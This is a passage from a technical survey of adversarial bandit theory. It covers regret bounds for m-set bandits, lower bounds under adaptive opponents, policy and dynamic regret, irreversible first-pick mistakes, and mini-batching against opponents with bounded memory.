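| Bartlett and colleagues | finite set | $d^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | no |
| Lee and colleagues | general set | $d^{7/2}\sqrt T$ | yes |
| Zimmert and Lattimore | general set | $d\sqrt T$ | not known |
| Zimmert and Lattimore | general set | $d^2\sqrt T$ | yes |
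| Bacchiocchi and colleagues | m of d items, m ≤ d/2 | $\sqrt{dmT}$ | yes |

The last row concerns *m-set bandits*, in which the gambler selects m of d items and sees only their total loss. There are $K = \binom{d}{m}$ possible selections, about 10 billion for 10 items out of 50. Zimmert and Lattimore's strategy for finite sets already had regret of order $\sqrt{dT\ln(K/\delta)}$ for this problem, but a direct implementation must store all K weights. The best earlier bounds for polynomial-time strategies were of order $d\sqrt{mT}$ and $m\sqrt{dT}$. For 10 items out of 50, the factors in front of $\sqrt T$ are 158 and 71, compared with 22 for $\sqrt{dm}$.

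Bacchiocchi and colleagues reach the better rate by changing the bonus. Zimmert and Lattimore give each selection a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of its estimated loss. When m = 1, this bonus is proportional to 1/p, as in Exp3.P. For larger m, the bonus depends on pairs of items, so the weight of a selection is no longer a product of one weight per item, and the gambler cannot store the weights compactly.

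The new strategy uses a somewhat larger bonus that is a sum over items. If $\mu_i$ is the probability that item i is in the selection, then, up to a constant factor, a selected item contributes $(1-\mu_i)/\mu_i$ and an unselected one contributes $\mu_i/(1-\mu_i)$. With this bonus, 50 numbers are enough to represent the probabilities of all 10 billion selections.

These contributions become very large when some $\mu_i$ is close to 0 or 1. After each update, the gambler therefore moves to a nearby distribution that keeps every $\mu_i$ at least a small distance from 0 and 1. This replaces forced exploration, so the gambler needs no separate random picks. The larger bonus raises the regret by only a constant factor.

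## What an adaptive opponent can force and an oblivious one cannot

The high-probability bounds for Exp3.P and Exp3-IX contain a ln K because their proofs must cover all K arms at once. In 2010, Audibert and Bubeck removed it for oblivious opponents by proving a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$, with no K inside the logarithm. Whether a better strategy could also remove it for adaptive opponents stayed open until 2026, when Bacchiocchi and colleagues built an opponent that makes the ln K unavoidable.

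### A bonus that runs out

The opponent secretly picks about one arm in 32 at random and makes these arms favourable. In each round it draws one number $Z_t$ between −1 and 1, uniformly at random, and uses it for every arm. An ordinary arm costs $(1+Z_t)/2$. A favourable arm costs slightly less:

$$\frac{1+Z_t}{2} - \varepsilon\,(1-Z_t^2).$$

Once the gambler has played a favourable arm $N = 4T/K$ times, four times an equal share of the rounds, the opponent permanently removes that arm's bonus.

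This design makes the bonus hard to notice. The gambler sees only one loss per round, so it cannot compare two arms under the same $Z_t$. The bonus also shrinks to 0 as $Z_t$ approaches −1 or 1, which keeps the losses of both kinds of arm between 0 and 1. The gambler therefore cannot be certain from any single loss whether an arm is ordinary or favourable. But the shared noise cancels in the regret, leaving only the bonuses.

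In a game with 32,000 arms, 320 million rounds and ε = 0.002, suppose 1,000 arms are favourable and each keeps its bonus for 40,000 plays. However the gambler plays, it receives a bonus in at most 1,000 × 40,000 = 40 million rounds, or one round in eight. These bonuses are worth at most 0.002 each, or 80,000 in total. A favourable arm that the gambler plays fewer than 40,000 times keeps its bonus in all 320 million rounds. Since $1-Z_t^2$ averages 2/3, its total loss is about 427,000 lower than an ordinary arm's.

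Staying with an arm uses up its bonus, so the gambler can't just look for one favourable arm and stay with it, as it could if the bonuses lasted forever. The regret is large if even one favourable arm still has its bonus at the end, so the gambler has to use up the bonuses of all 1,000. It has enough rounds to play 8,000 arms 40,000 times each, so this would be easy if it knew which arms to play.

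### Why some favourable arm survives

Among 1,000 favourable arms, a few will look ordinary by chance, and the gambler is likely to give up on at least one of them too early. To prove this, Bacchiocchi and colleagues compare two nearly identical games in which the opponent draws a random set W of K/32 + 1 arms and then draws one arm J from W.

- In game P, every arm in W except J is favourable.
- In game Q, every arm in W is favourable, including J.

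The gambler's observations can differ between the games only when it plays J, and only in the first N plays of J.

Let A be the event that the gambler plays every arm in W other than J at least N times. If A happens in game P, the gambler uses up every bonus. Let E be the event that A happens and the gambler plays J fewer than N times.

In game P, J is an ordinary arm chosen at random from outside the favourable set, and the gambler cannot single it out. At most a quarter of all arms can reach N plays, so when A happens, J has at least a 3/4 chance of being played fewer than N times. Hence $P(E) \ge \frac34 P(A)$.

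In game Q, J is one of K/32 + 1 favourable arms, and again the gambler cannot distinguish it from the others. For E to happen, J must be the only one of these arms that keeps its bonus. So $Q(E) \le 1/(K/32+1)$, or 1/1,001 in the example.

A gambler who usually managed to use up every bonus in game P would therefore make E common in P and rare in Q. But the games are too similar for that. One can measure the difference by the relative entropy D, which limits how far the probability of any event can change from one game to the other. Each of the first N plays of J adds about $\frac83\varepsilon^2$ to D, so D is at most about 0.43 in the example. A standard inequality then gives

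$$P(E) \le \frac{D + \ln 2}{\ln(1/Q(E))} \le \frac{0.43 + 0.69}{6.91} \approx 0.16,$$

and hence $P(A) \le 0.22$. In at least 78% of games, some favourable arm keeps its bonus to the end.

A favourable arm that keeps its bonus throughout yields $\frac23\varepsilon T$ on average. Games without such an arm lower this average by at most $0.22\,\varepsilon T$, and the gambler collects at most $\frac18\varepsilon T$. Subtracting both amounts leaves an expected regret of at least about $0.32\,\varepsilon T$, or more than 200,000. Since regret can never exceed $\varepsilon T = 640{,}000$ here, it must be above 100,000 in at least 15% of games.

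With more arms, Q(E) shrinks and ln(1/Q(E)) grows like ln K. The opponent can then use a larger D, also of order ln K, while keeping P(A) small. This allows a bonus of order $\sqrt{K\ln K/T}$ and so a regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. As with other randomised opponents, some fixed choice of the favourable arms and the noise forces at least as much regret.

### The four rates

With a second construction, the opponent can force regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$ with probability at least δ. By using whichever construction forces more regret, the opponent can force regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$, again with probability at least δ. The paper comes with a formalisation in the proof checker Lean.

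*Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) gives the matching lower bound for oblivious opponents. In the construction, arm 1 is slightly better than the ordinary arms, and one other arm may be better still. When arm 1 is the best, the gambler plays at least one of the others no more than T/(K − 1) times on average. If the opponent improves that arm, the gambler has a small but definite chance of not noticing.

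| Opponent | Regret | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | at most order $\sqrt{KT\ln(1/\delta)}$, with probability at least 1 − δ | Audibert and Bubeck, 2010 | $T \ge 81K\ln(1/\delta)$, small δ |
| Oblivious | at least $\frac{1}{27}\sqrt{(K-1)T\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}$, with probability at least δ/2 | Gerchinovitz and Lattimore | $T \ge 32(K-1)\ln(2/\delta)$, δ < 1/4 |
| Adaptive | at most order $\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$, with probability at least 1 − δ | Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006 | large T, small δ |
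| Adaptive | at least $2^{-43}\sqrt{KT\ln(K/\delta)}$, with probability at least δ | Bacchiocchi and colleagues | $T \ge 64K^2 + 4K\ln(1/\delta)$, rounded up, $\delta \le 2^{-36}$ |

When δ is held constant, the adaptive rate is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln K}$. This factor is about 1.52 for 10 arms and 2.63 for 1,000 arms, so adaptivity hurts the gambler little in this respect unless K is enormous. For δ = 0.01, the ratio of the two square roots is smaller, at 1.22 for 10 arms and 1.58 for 1,000.

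The last bound is useless as a numerical guarantee because its constant is $2^{-43}$, about one in nine trillion. The formal proof also uses the withdrawn bonus only when there are at least $2^{32}$ arms, about 4.3 billion. With fewer arms, ln K is at most 22.2, so the small constant offsets it and the bound can be proved with an oblivious opponent. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows with K, but not how much an adaptive opponent gains with ten arms. The example above shows that the idea already works with 32,000 arms.

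The gambler needs to know δ in advance to reach the upper bounds in the table. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show that this matters even against oblivious opponents. Suppose a strategy has expected regret of at most $C\sqrt{(K-1)T}$ on every table of losses. Then for every small enough δ and long enough game, some table gives it a regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{(K-1)T}\,\ln\frac{1}{4\delta}}{203\,C}$$

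with probability at least δ/2. The logarithm is now outside the square root, as in Neu's bound for the version of Exp3-IX that works for every δ.

### Which regret shows the gap

The gap appears in expected regret as well as in the high-probability bounds. An oblivious opponent can force expected regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ at most, while an adaptive opponent can force order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$, which Exp3-IX and Accounts match.

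Pseudo-regret does not show a gap between adaptive and oblivious opponents. Audibert and Bubeck's strategy with power-law weights has a pseudo-regret of at most $2\sqrt{2KT}$ against both, because the proof averages over the current draw with the past held fixed, as in the proof for Exp3. The pseudo-regret bound that Bacchiocchi and colleagues cite for adaptive opponents contains a factor of $\sqrt{\ln K}$, so it would not settle the question on its own.

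Suppose a gambler uses that strategy against the withdrawn-bonus opponent, with the favourable arms fixed before play and $K$ very large. The gambler's pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$, but its expected regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$. This gap is possible only because different favourable arms survive in different games, so no arm named in advance survives often enough to beat the gambler by order $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ on average.

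Policy regret gives a third answer. Someone who always played the same favourable arm would use up its bonus in the first 40,000 rounds of the example and reduce their total loss by only about 53 over the whole game. The gambler never incurs more than the ordinary loss in a round, so its policy regret is at most about 53, however it plays. Yet its expected regret is more than 200,000, because that measure counts the low losses of an arm at the end of the game, which are low only because the gambler left that arm alone.

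### Fast learning on random arms

If each arm has a fixed payoff distribution, a good strategy has regret of order $\ln T$, far below $\sqrt T$. A gambler who doesn't know whether the payoffs come from fixed distributions or from an opponent would like one strategy that does well in both cases. Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins came close in 2012 with a strategy whose pseudo-regret on random arms is of order $(\ln T)^2$. Against adaptive opponents, its regret is of order $\sqrt T$ with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

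The $(\ln T)^2$ can be reduced to $\ln T$ if the gambler only wants low pseudo-regret against the opponent, but not if the gambler wants low expected regret against an adaptive opponent (Auer and Chiang, 2016, *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*).

The construction has two arms. Arm 1 always gives a loss of 1/2, and arm 2 gives a loss of 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise. The game runs in phases, the first with about $T^\alpha$ rounds for some α < 1 and each later one three times as long as the one before. A gambler with regret of order ln T can play arm 2 only about ln T times in all. There are also about ln T phases, so in some phase the gambler plays arm 2 only a constant number of times on average, however long the phase is.

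When the phase begins, the opponent works out which phase it is, lowers arm 2's chance of a unit loss to 3/8, and then watches the gambler.

- If the gambler hardly plays arm 2 during the phase, the arm stays good for the rest of the game. The gambler loses an average of 1/8 per round compared with arm 2 for the whole phase. Arm 2's poor record in the earlier phases cannot make up for this, because together they are less than half as long.
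- If the gambler plays arm 2 more than a set number of times, the opponent makes it bad again at once. The gambler has gained almost nothing from its discovery, and arm 1 is again the better arm.

A handful of draws can easily mislead the gambler, so the first case is not very rare. For any α < 1 and κ > 0, the expected regret in a long enough game is at least

$$\frac{T^{\alpha-\kappa}}{128} - 3\sqrt{T\ln T},$$

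which is nearly proportional to T when α is close to 1 and κ is close to 0. To make the first case rare enough, the gambler would have to play arm 2 about ln T times in each of about ln T phases. That is why $(\ln T)^2$ is the threshold. The games must be extremely long, though. For a gambler with regret $C\ln T$ on random arms, the proof gives a bound above order $\sqrt T$ only when T exceeds about $e^{1125C}$.

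An oblivious opponent can make arm 2 good at the same moment but cannot respond to the gambler noticing by making it bad again. It still causes a large regret with small probability, so a high-probability guarantee is impossible here too. But in the other games, a gambler who switches from arm 1 to arm 2 at the right time can earn more than by playing either arm throughout, and this negative regret can offset the large regret in the average.

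Auer and Chiang's strategy, SAPO, relies on this balance. Once an arm looks bad, SAPO stops playing it regularly but occasionally tests it for improvement, less and less often as long as it still looks bad. After enough signs of improvement, SAPO switches to Exp3.P for the rest of the game. A single test has at most a 4% chance of missing a substantial improvement. Repeated tests take time, but the lead the gambler built over that arm while it was bad makes up for the delay.

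SAPO has a pseudo-regret of order ln T on random arms and of order $\sqrt{T\ln T}$ against opponents, even adaptive ones. But its expected regret against the adaptive opponent above is still large. When that opponent makes arm 2 bad again, the gambler gains a lot compared with arm 2, but this gain doesn't reduce the expected regret, which is measured against the best arm, now arm 1. The threshold opponent exploits Exp3 in the same way.

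### Following a changing best arm

All the measures so far compare the gambler with a single arm. *Dynamic regret* compares it with the best arm of each round:

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\ell_t(X_t) - \min_j \ell_t(j)\right).$$

In this context, researchers call ordinary regret *static*. Dynamic regret is always at least as large, and the gambler can keep it low only if the losses do not change too often. If they change at most S − 1 times, the best possible rates are of order $\sqrt{KT}$ for static regret and $\sqrt{SKT}$ for dynamic regret, up to logarithms. Exp3.S, another strategy from the 2002 paper on Exp3, can reach either rate, but each requires different settings. To keep up with changes, the gambler must explore about $\sqrt S$ times as often as for static regret.

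Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that no strategy can reach both rates against an adaptive opponent. Their opponent offers a safe arm with an average loss of $\frac12 - \frac78\Delta$. Among the other K − 1 arms, one hidden arm has an average loss of $\frac12 - \Delta$ and the rest have 1/2. Each wrong guess at the hidden arm adds $\frac78\Delta$ to the gambler's average loss compared with playing the safe arm, while the hidden arm's average loss is only $\frac18\Delta$ lower than the safe arm's.

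The opponent starts a new phase with a new hidden arm as soon as the gambler has played the K − 1 risky arms about $K/(192\Delta^2)$ times in total, just before the gambler could reliably find the current hidden arm. If the gambler keeps searching, it loses reward on every search and never gets to use what it learned, so its static regret grows with each phase. If it gives up, the phase never changes, and the gambler earns $\frac18\Delta$ less per round than the hidden arm would give until the game ends.

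Marinov and Zimmert tune Δ to show that a static regret of order $C\sqrt{KT}$ implies a worst-case dynamic regret of order at least $\frac{S}{C}\sqrt{KT}$, if S is at least of order $C^2$ and the bound does not exceed T. When C is constant, this is $\sqrt S$ times the best dynamic rate, or ten times for S = 100. The bound holds even if the gambler learns of each new phase immediately. They also give strategies that achieve every such trade-off, up to logarithmic factors. Their result is about pseudo-regret, so it does not depend on choosing the stricter measure, unlike the ln K gap and the result of Auer and Chiang.

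This also explains why running one strategy on top of another can lose the guarantees that each has against adaptive opponents. One such design divides the game into blocks. A top-level Exp3 chooses a learning rate for each block, and a fresh copy of Exp3.S plays the block with that rate. The top-level Exp3 treats a whole block as a single round, and its guarantee assumes that the opponent cannot respond to a round's draw during that round. But the opponent sees the picks inside the block, which depend on the learning rate drawn, and can react to them before the block ends.

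### The same trap without the reaction

Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, found a simpler opponent for a game with two arms and no noise. Arm 1 always gives a loss of 1/2. Arm 2 usually gives a loss of 1, but the opponent may lower it to 0 for a while. The opponent divides the game into S/2 blocks. In any block where it expects the gambler to try arm 2 fewer than N times, it finds the window of $M = T/(SN)$ rounds in which the gambler is least likely to try arm 2, and sets that arm's loss to 0 there. If the gambler tries arm 2 during the window, the opponent immediately raises the loss back to 1.

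With a million rounds and S = 100, there are 50 blocks of 20,000 rounds. Take N = 10, so that M = 1,000. A gambler that tries arm 2 ten times in every block, without ever finding its loss at zero, loses 250 more over the whole game than if it had always played arm 1. If it tries arm 2 less often, it has at least an even chance of missing the entire window in each block. Each missed window adds 500 to its dynamic regret, so the expected total is at least 12,500. In general, the product of static and dynamic regret is at least of order ST. A static regret of order $\sqrt T$ therefore forces a dynamic regret of at least order $S\sqrt T$, even if the gambler knows S.

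An oblivious opponent cannot end a window of zero loss because the gambler has found it. Qian and Wei give an example with $\sqrt T$ blocks of $\sqrt T$ rounds each. In each block, arm 2 has zero loss during one window of at most half the block. For T = 100 million, there are 10,000 blocks of 10,000 rounds. A gambler could try arm 2 in one round out of 100 and stay with it for as long as its loss is zero.

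In a block without a window, these trials would add about 50 to the loss from always playing arm 1. If there is a window of 2,000 rounds, the gambler finds it after about 100 rounds and then loses 1/2 less per round for the other 1,900. That reduces its loss by 950, which more than makes up for the trials. If the window lasts only 50 rounds, the gambler will probably miss it, but ignoring arm 2 altogether would give a dynamic regret of only 25.

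So a gambler who knew the length of each window could explore when the window was longer than 200 rounds and otherwise ignore arm 2. On average, it would do at least as well as arm 1 in every block, and its dynamic regret would be at most about 100 per block, or a million in total. The real gambler does not know the lengths, but it can adjust how often it explores from block to block. Qian and Wei make this adjustment with Blackwell approachability, a 1950s method for keeping several running totals low at once.

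The resulting strategy has a static regret of order $\sqrt T$ and a dynamic regret of order $T^{3/4}$. If the opponent could react, any strategy would have a static regret of at least order $T^{5/8}$ or a dynamic regret of at least order $T^{7/8}$. For $T = 10^8$, ignoring constants, the opponent could therefore raise the static regret from 10,000 to 100,000 or the dynamic regret from one million to ten million.

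Qian and Wei extend the strategy to any number of arms and any oblivious opponent whose losses change at most S − 1 times. With high probability, the extended strategy achieves both optimal rates up to logarithmic factors. The gambler must know S, and the losses must be free of noise between changes, so that a single play can reveal that an arm has changed. No one yet knows whether a gambler can achieve both rates without these two assumptions.

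## An opponent that never forgives the first move

Exp3-IX and similar strategies guarantee low ordinary regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues question how useful that guarantee is when the opponent reacts. Ordinary regret compares the gambler with someone who secretly plays one fixed arm in every round while the opponent keeps reacting to the gambler's real picks. Nobody can do this against an opponent that sees every pick, so it is unclear why the gambler should care about the comparison.

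### Making the other arms look bad

A gambler can lower its ordinary regret by losing less or by making the other arms lose more. Suppose both arms have a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, the opponent gives both arms a loss of 1 if the gambler played arm 1 in the previous round, and 0 if it played arm 2. A gambler who plays arm 1 in all of 100,000 rounds loses 99,999. Arm 2 had the same losses in those rounds, so the ordinary regret is 0, even though a gambler who always played arm 2 would have lost nothing.

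Arora and colleagues use an example of this kind and remark that such a gambler only learns to "make its competitors look bad". Exp3 would not detect the problem either, because it attributes each loss to the arm it has just drawn, but here the pick one round earlier caused it.

Policy regret, which accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to the other arm, is 99,999 in this example. But Arora and colleagues prove that no gambler can keep policy regret low against every opponent.

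### One bad first pick

For any gambler, let y be the arm it is most likely to pick in round 1, and let p be the probability that it picks y. With K arms, p is at least 1/K. In Arora and colleagues' proof, the opponent assigns a loss of 0 to every arm in round 1. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 to every arm if the gambler started with y, and 0 otherwise.

After round 1, the gambler's picks make no difference. It loses T − 1 if it started with y and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is p(T − 1). Someone who always played any other arm would lose nothing. The policy regret is therefore

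$$P_T = p\,(T-1) \ge \frac{T-1}{K},$$

which is proportional to T for any fixed number of arms. But in every round all arms cost the same, so the realised regret is exactly 0 in every game.

If the game has two arms and lasts 100,000 rounds, and the player picks the first arm uniformly at random, the opponent can choose y = 1. The game then goes one of two ways.

| First pick | Chance | Gambler's loss | Total of arm 1 | Total of arm 2 | Realised regret |
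|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 1/2 | 99,999 | 99,999 | 99,999 | 0 |
| Arm 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The gambler loses 49,999.5 on average and would have lost nothing by always playing arm 2, so the policy regret is 49,999.5. Favoring one arm on the first pick would only help the opponent, who would choose that arm as y.

With more than two arms, the opponent can cause even more regret by reversing the rule. It makes the gambler's least likely first pick the only safe one, and any other first pick brings a loss of 1 in every later round. The policy regret is then at least (1 − 1/K)(T − 1), or about 90,000 with ten arms and 100,000 rounds.

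Seeing the losses of all arms would not help the gambler, who makes the first pick before seeing any losses and cannot undo it. Knowing the opponent's rule, except for which arm is y, would not help either. If the opponent draws y uniformly at random before the game, every gambler has a 1/K chance of picking it first.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves the same linear lower bound for Markov games, in which both sides' moves also change the state of the game. The opponent in the proof remembers the policy the learner used in the first episode.

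### An opponent that copies Exp3's probabilities

Arora and colleagues also describe an opponent aimed only at Exp3. It knows the strategy and every past pick, so it can compute the probability $p_t(j)$ with which Exp3 is about to draw each arm. It then sets the loss of each arm to that probability:

$$\ell_t(j) = p_t(j).$$

Exp3's expected loss in the round is $\sum_j p_t(j)^2$, which is never less than 1/K.

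Exp3 estimates the loss of the drawn arm as $p_t(j)/p_t(j) = 1$, so each arm's estimated total is the number of times Exp3 has drawn it. Each draw of an arm makes it less likely to be drawn again, which keeps the counts nearly equal and the probabilities close to 1/K. With 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, by a rough calculation, each count stays within about 15 of an equal share most of the time, and each probability within about 3% of 0.1. Exp3 loses about 10,000 in total.

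Now suppose someone plays arm j in every round. The opponent feeds these picks into its copy of Exp3, which lowers the weight of arm j by a factor $e^{-\eta}$ each time. The loss in round t is

$$\frac{e^{-\eta(t-1)}}{e^{-\eta(t-1)} + K - 1},$$

which soon becomes tiny. Adding up the rounds gives a total of about

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\frac{K}{K-1},$$

or 49 in the example, where η is about 0.0021. Exp3's policy regret is therefore nearly 10,000. With two arms, Exp3 loses about 50,000 and a constant arm about 263.

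Exp3's pseudo-regret is only about 10 in the ten-arm game. By symmetry, each arm has an average probability of 1/10 in every round, so its expected total loss is exactly 10,000, almost the same as Exp3's.

Unlike the first opponent, this one lets the gambler recover from earlier moves. At any point, the gambler could switch permanently to the arm it is currently least likely to play and lose no more than about 49 from then on. Exp3 never learns this because it would have to play one arm about 350 times in a row just to halve that arm's loss. A strategy that tries each arm for a long stretch could learn it.

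### Choosing between the measures

Policy regret compares the gambler's loss with a natural benchmark, the loss the gambler would have had by playing arm j all along. The gambler usually cannot compute this benchmark, even after seeing the whole table of losses, because it depends on how the opponent would have reacted to picks the gambler never made. No strategy can keep policy regret low against every opponent.

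A gambler can keep ordinary regret low against every opponent, which is enough to secure the value of a repeated zero-sum game. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that policy regret can also express this goal if the comparison allows mixtures of actions. When the opponent always gives the worst reply to the gambler's current mixture, the best constant mixture loses exactly the value of the game. In the earlier two-by-two example, Exp3's policy regret was −16,140 or lower compared with single rows, but it is between 0 and 527 compared with the best mixture, which loses 1/3 per round.

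Ordinary regret also makes sense when the gambler's picks hardly affect the losses. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give the example of an investor who puts a small amount into one stock at a time and has no measurable effect on the market. If past picks can change any loss by at most ε, pseudo-regret and policy regret differ by at most εT over T rounds. With ε = 0.0001 and 100,000 rounds, the difference is at most 10.

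Against an opponent that reacts strongly, it can be impossible to keep both measures low together, even when each can be kept low separately. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that this can happen even if the opponent remembers only the last two picks. The two-arm game below is a slight variation on the one in that paper.

- If the last two picks were the same arm, playing it again costs 1/2 and switching costs 1/4.
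- If the last two picks were different, both arms cost 1.

A gambler who always plays the same arm loses 1/2 per round. Switching reduces the loss by 1/4 for one round but raises it to 1 in the next, so a gambler with low policy regret can switch only rarely. But whenever the gambler stays, the other arm would have lost only 1/4. The average loss of the two arms in those rounds is 3/8, which is 1/8 less than the gambler's, so at least one arm has a total loss about T/8 lower than the gambler's over the whole game.

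A gambler who switches in every round has almost no ordinary regret, because both arms always cost 1, but its policy regret is about T/2. Counting the rounds of each kind gives, for every gambler,

$$\text{pseudo-regret} + \tfrac32 \times \text{policy regret} \ge \frac{T-7}{8}.$$

With 100,000 rounds, at least one of the two must be about 5,000 or more.

In the version that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues sketch, the gambler loses 0 instead of 1/4 when switching arms, which leaves a loophole. A gambler who plays each arm twice in turn loses 0 and 1 alternately. That is an average of 1/2 per round, the same as always playing one arm, and the gambler's ordinary regret is negative. Setting the loss for switching to 1/4 closes the loophole.

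The conflict disappears if the opponent is a player with its own interests and a *stable* strategy, one that changes little when the other side's last few moves change. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues show that Exp3 is stable, and that low ordinary regret against such an opponent implies low policy regret. However, their version of policy regret replaces only the last m picks before each round, so it would not count the harm from a bad first pick.

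### Irreversible mistakes

The first-pick opponent resembles an older example called Heaven and Hell, in which one first action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell which is which. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Marcus Hutter discusses a way to judge a learner that resembles ordinary regret. It counts the rounds in which a fully informed player, given the history as it happened, would have chosen differently. A wrong first move then counts as one mistake, however much reward it loses later. Hutter calls this "fairer", since the learner did not have the information to choose correctly.

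Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a learner in Hell then counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad. Their concern is AI systems such as self-driving cars, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Both arguments seem right. It is unfair to blame the gambler for an unlucky first pick, but a measure that ignores the consequences of that pick cannot show whether the strategy is safe to use.

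Plaut and colleagues divide the ways around the problem into three groups: assuming that every error is recoverable, giving the learner enough prior knowledge to avoid disaster, and letting it ask for help. They choose the third and compare the learner with a mentor who starts from the same state but then follows its own path, which is similar to the comparison in policy regret. Under some standard assumptions, and if what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones, both its regret and the number of questions it asks can grow more slowly than T. Against the first-pick opponent, one question before round 1 would be enough.

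Most research on policy regret has restricted the opponent. The idea goes back to Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002). *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory* studied losses that depend on past actions as well as the current one, such as when actions have long-term effects or switching actions has a cost. In the full-information game, their strategy's loss per round exceeds that of the best of a finite set of reference strategies by order $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ when losses have no memory. Arora and colleagues credit them with addressing the problem ten years earlier, though without explaining what was wrong with ordinary regret.

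In *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* (2004), Farias and Megiddo also noted that reactive environments need a subtler definition of what a learner can find out about an option's value. According to Arora and colleagues, the pair assumed in a later paper that a player can estimate the value of any constant action by repeating it for long enough, starting at any point in the game. The first-pick opponent violates this assumption from round 2 onwards.

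### How quickly a gambler must be able to recover

Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, asked which environments let a player recover from mistakes well enough to learn. They call an environment *recoverable* if a player who knows it can still reach the best long-run average reward after any finite sequence of actions. For any countable list of such environments, a single strategy gets arbitrarily close to the best average infinitely often, whichever environment on the list the player faces. Between those times, however, its average may keep getting worse.

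Ryabko and Hutter also require fast recovery, so that the average settles at the best value. Suppose a player acts badly for k rounds and then learns which environment it is in. In a *value-stable* environment, this player can from then on keep up with someone who acted optimally from the start, except for a shortfall that grows more slowly than k. For any countable list of value-stable environments, a single strategy achieves the best long-run average in all of them.

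They show why speed matters with an example, given here in terms of losses. Arm A always has a loss of 1/2. Arm B has a loss of 1 at first, but this can drop to 0 once the gambler has played A at least s times and has played B more times in a row than it has played A in total. The number s differs between environments, and in one of them B's loss never drops.

After 1,000 picks of A, a gambler must lose 1 in each of 1,001 consecutive rounds to test B, which raises its average loss from 1/2 to about 3/4. A failed test proves little, because s may be larger than 1,000. If the gambler keeps testing forever and B never becomes free, its average loss keeps returning to about 3/4. If it stops testing, it may lose 1/2 per round forever when it could have lost nothing. Where B can become free, the gambler can always recover, but recovery takes about as long as the mistake lasted.

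The first-pick opponent is not recoverable. For such environments, Ryabko and Hutter aim only for the best average that remains available after the worst possible history. Against the first-pick opponent, that average is a loss of 1 per round, so every gambler meets the goal. The opponent that copies Exp3, by contrast, lets the gambler recover with a small fixed loss.

An opponent that remembers only the last m picks also allows fast recovery. Once the gambler has played arm j for m rounds, its losses are the same as if it had played j from the start, so its earlier picks add at most m to its total loss. Arora and colleagues use this to prove sublinear policy regret, with explicit rates, for opponents with short memories. Ryabko and Hutter compare the gambler with the best possible strategy instead of the best single arm, but they need a countable list of environments and give no rates. Recent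 work such as *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still assumes a bounded memory.

The limit must apply to how long the gambler's picks affect the losses, not just to how far back the opponent looks. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, construct an opponent that looks back only one round but can still punish the gambler's first pick forever. With losses rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gambler loses at most 1/4 in a round when the opponent is generous and at least 3/4 when it is harsh. In round 1, the opponent plays one of two opening moves. After one of them, it is generous in round 2 only if the gambler started with arm 1, and after the other, only if the gambler started with arm 2. From round 3 on, it repeats its own previous move.

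The opponent chooses to be harsh after a first move that the gambler makes with probability at least 1/2, so the gambler loses at least 3/8 per round on average. Always playing the right arm would keep the opponent generous and limit the loss to at most 1/4 per round. The policy regret is therefore at least (T − 1)/8, or about 12,500 over 100,000 rounds.

Liu and colleagues rule out such opponents by requiring memory to fade. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the opponent's probability of any given move may differ between them by a factor of at most $1/(1-\gamma^{L+1})$, for some fixed γ < 1. With γ = 1/2 and nine identical rounds, everything earlier can change a probability by only about 0.1%. An opponent that repeats its own last move forever violates this condition, because its next move is certain to be generous after one history and harsh after another.

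## Opponents with short or structured memory

An opponent that remembers only the gambler's last few picks cannot punish a bad first move for long. Arora and colleagues call an opponent *m-memory-bounded* if the loss it assigns in a round depends only on the current pick and the m picks before it. With m = 0 the opponent is oblivious. A casino that charges for changing arms has m = 1, and so does a partner who plays tit for tat.

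Exp3 can have high policy regret even against an opponent with short memory. The earlier opponent, which assigns a loss of 1 to both arms after the player picks arm 1 and 0 to both after arm 2, has m = 1. Exp3's estimates favour neither arm on average, so by a rough calculation it keeps playing arm 1 in nearly half of all rounds, and its policy regret is close to T/2. This example shows that unmodified Exp3 cannot guarantee sublinear policy regret against opponents with bounded memory, a question Arora and colleagues left open.

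### Holding each pick for τ rounds

To keep policy regret low against such opponents, Arora and colleagues use *mini-batching*, which works with any ordinary bandit strategy. The gambler divides the game into batches of τ rounds and treats each batch as follows.

1. Ask the inner strategy, for instance Exp3, for one arm.
2. Play that arm for τ rounds, without telling the inner strategy anything.
3. Report the average loss of those τ rounds to the inner strategy, as if it were the loss of a single round.

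In the example above, suppose τ = 20. A batch on arm 1 has a loss of 1 in every round except possibly the first, so its average loss is at least 0.95. A batch on arm 2 has a loss of 0 in every round except possibly the first, so its average loss is at most 0.05. The inner Exp3 can now learn from these averages that arm 2 is better.

### Proof of the bound

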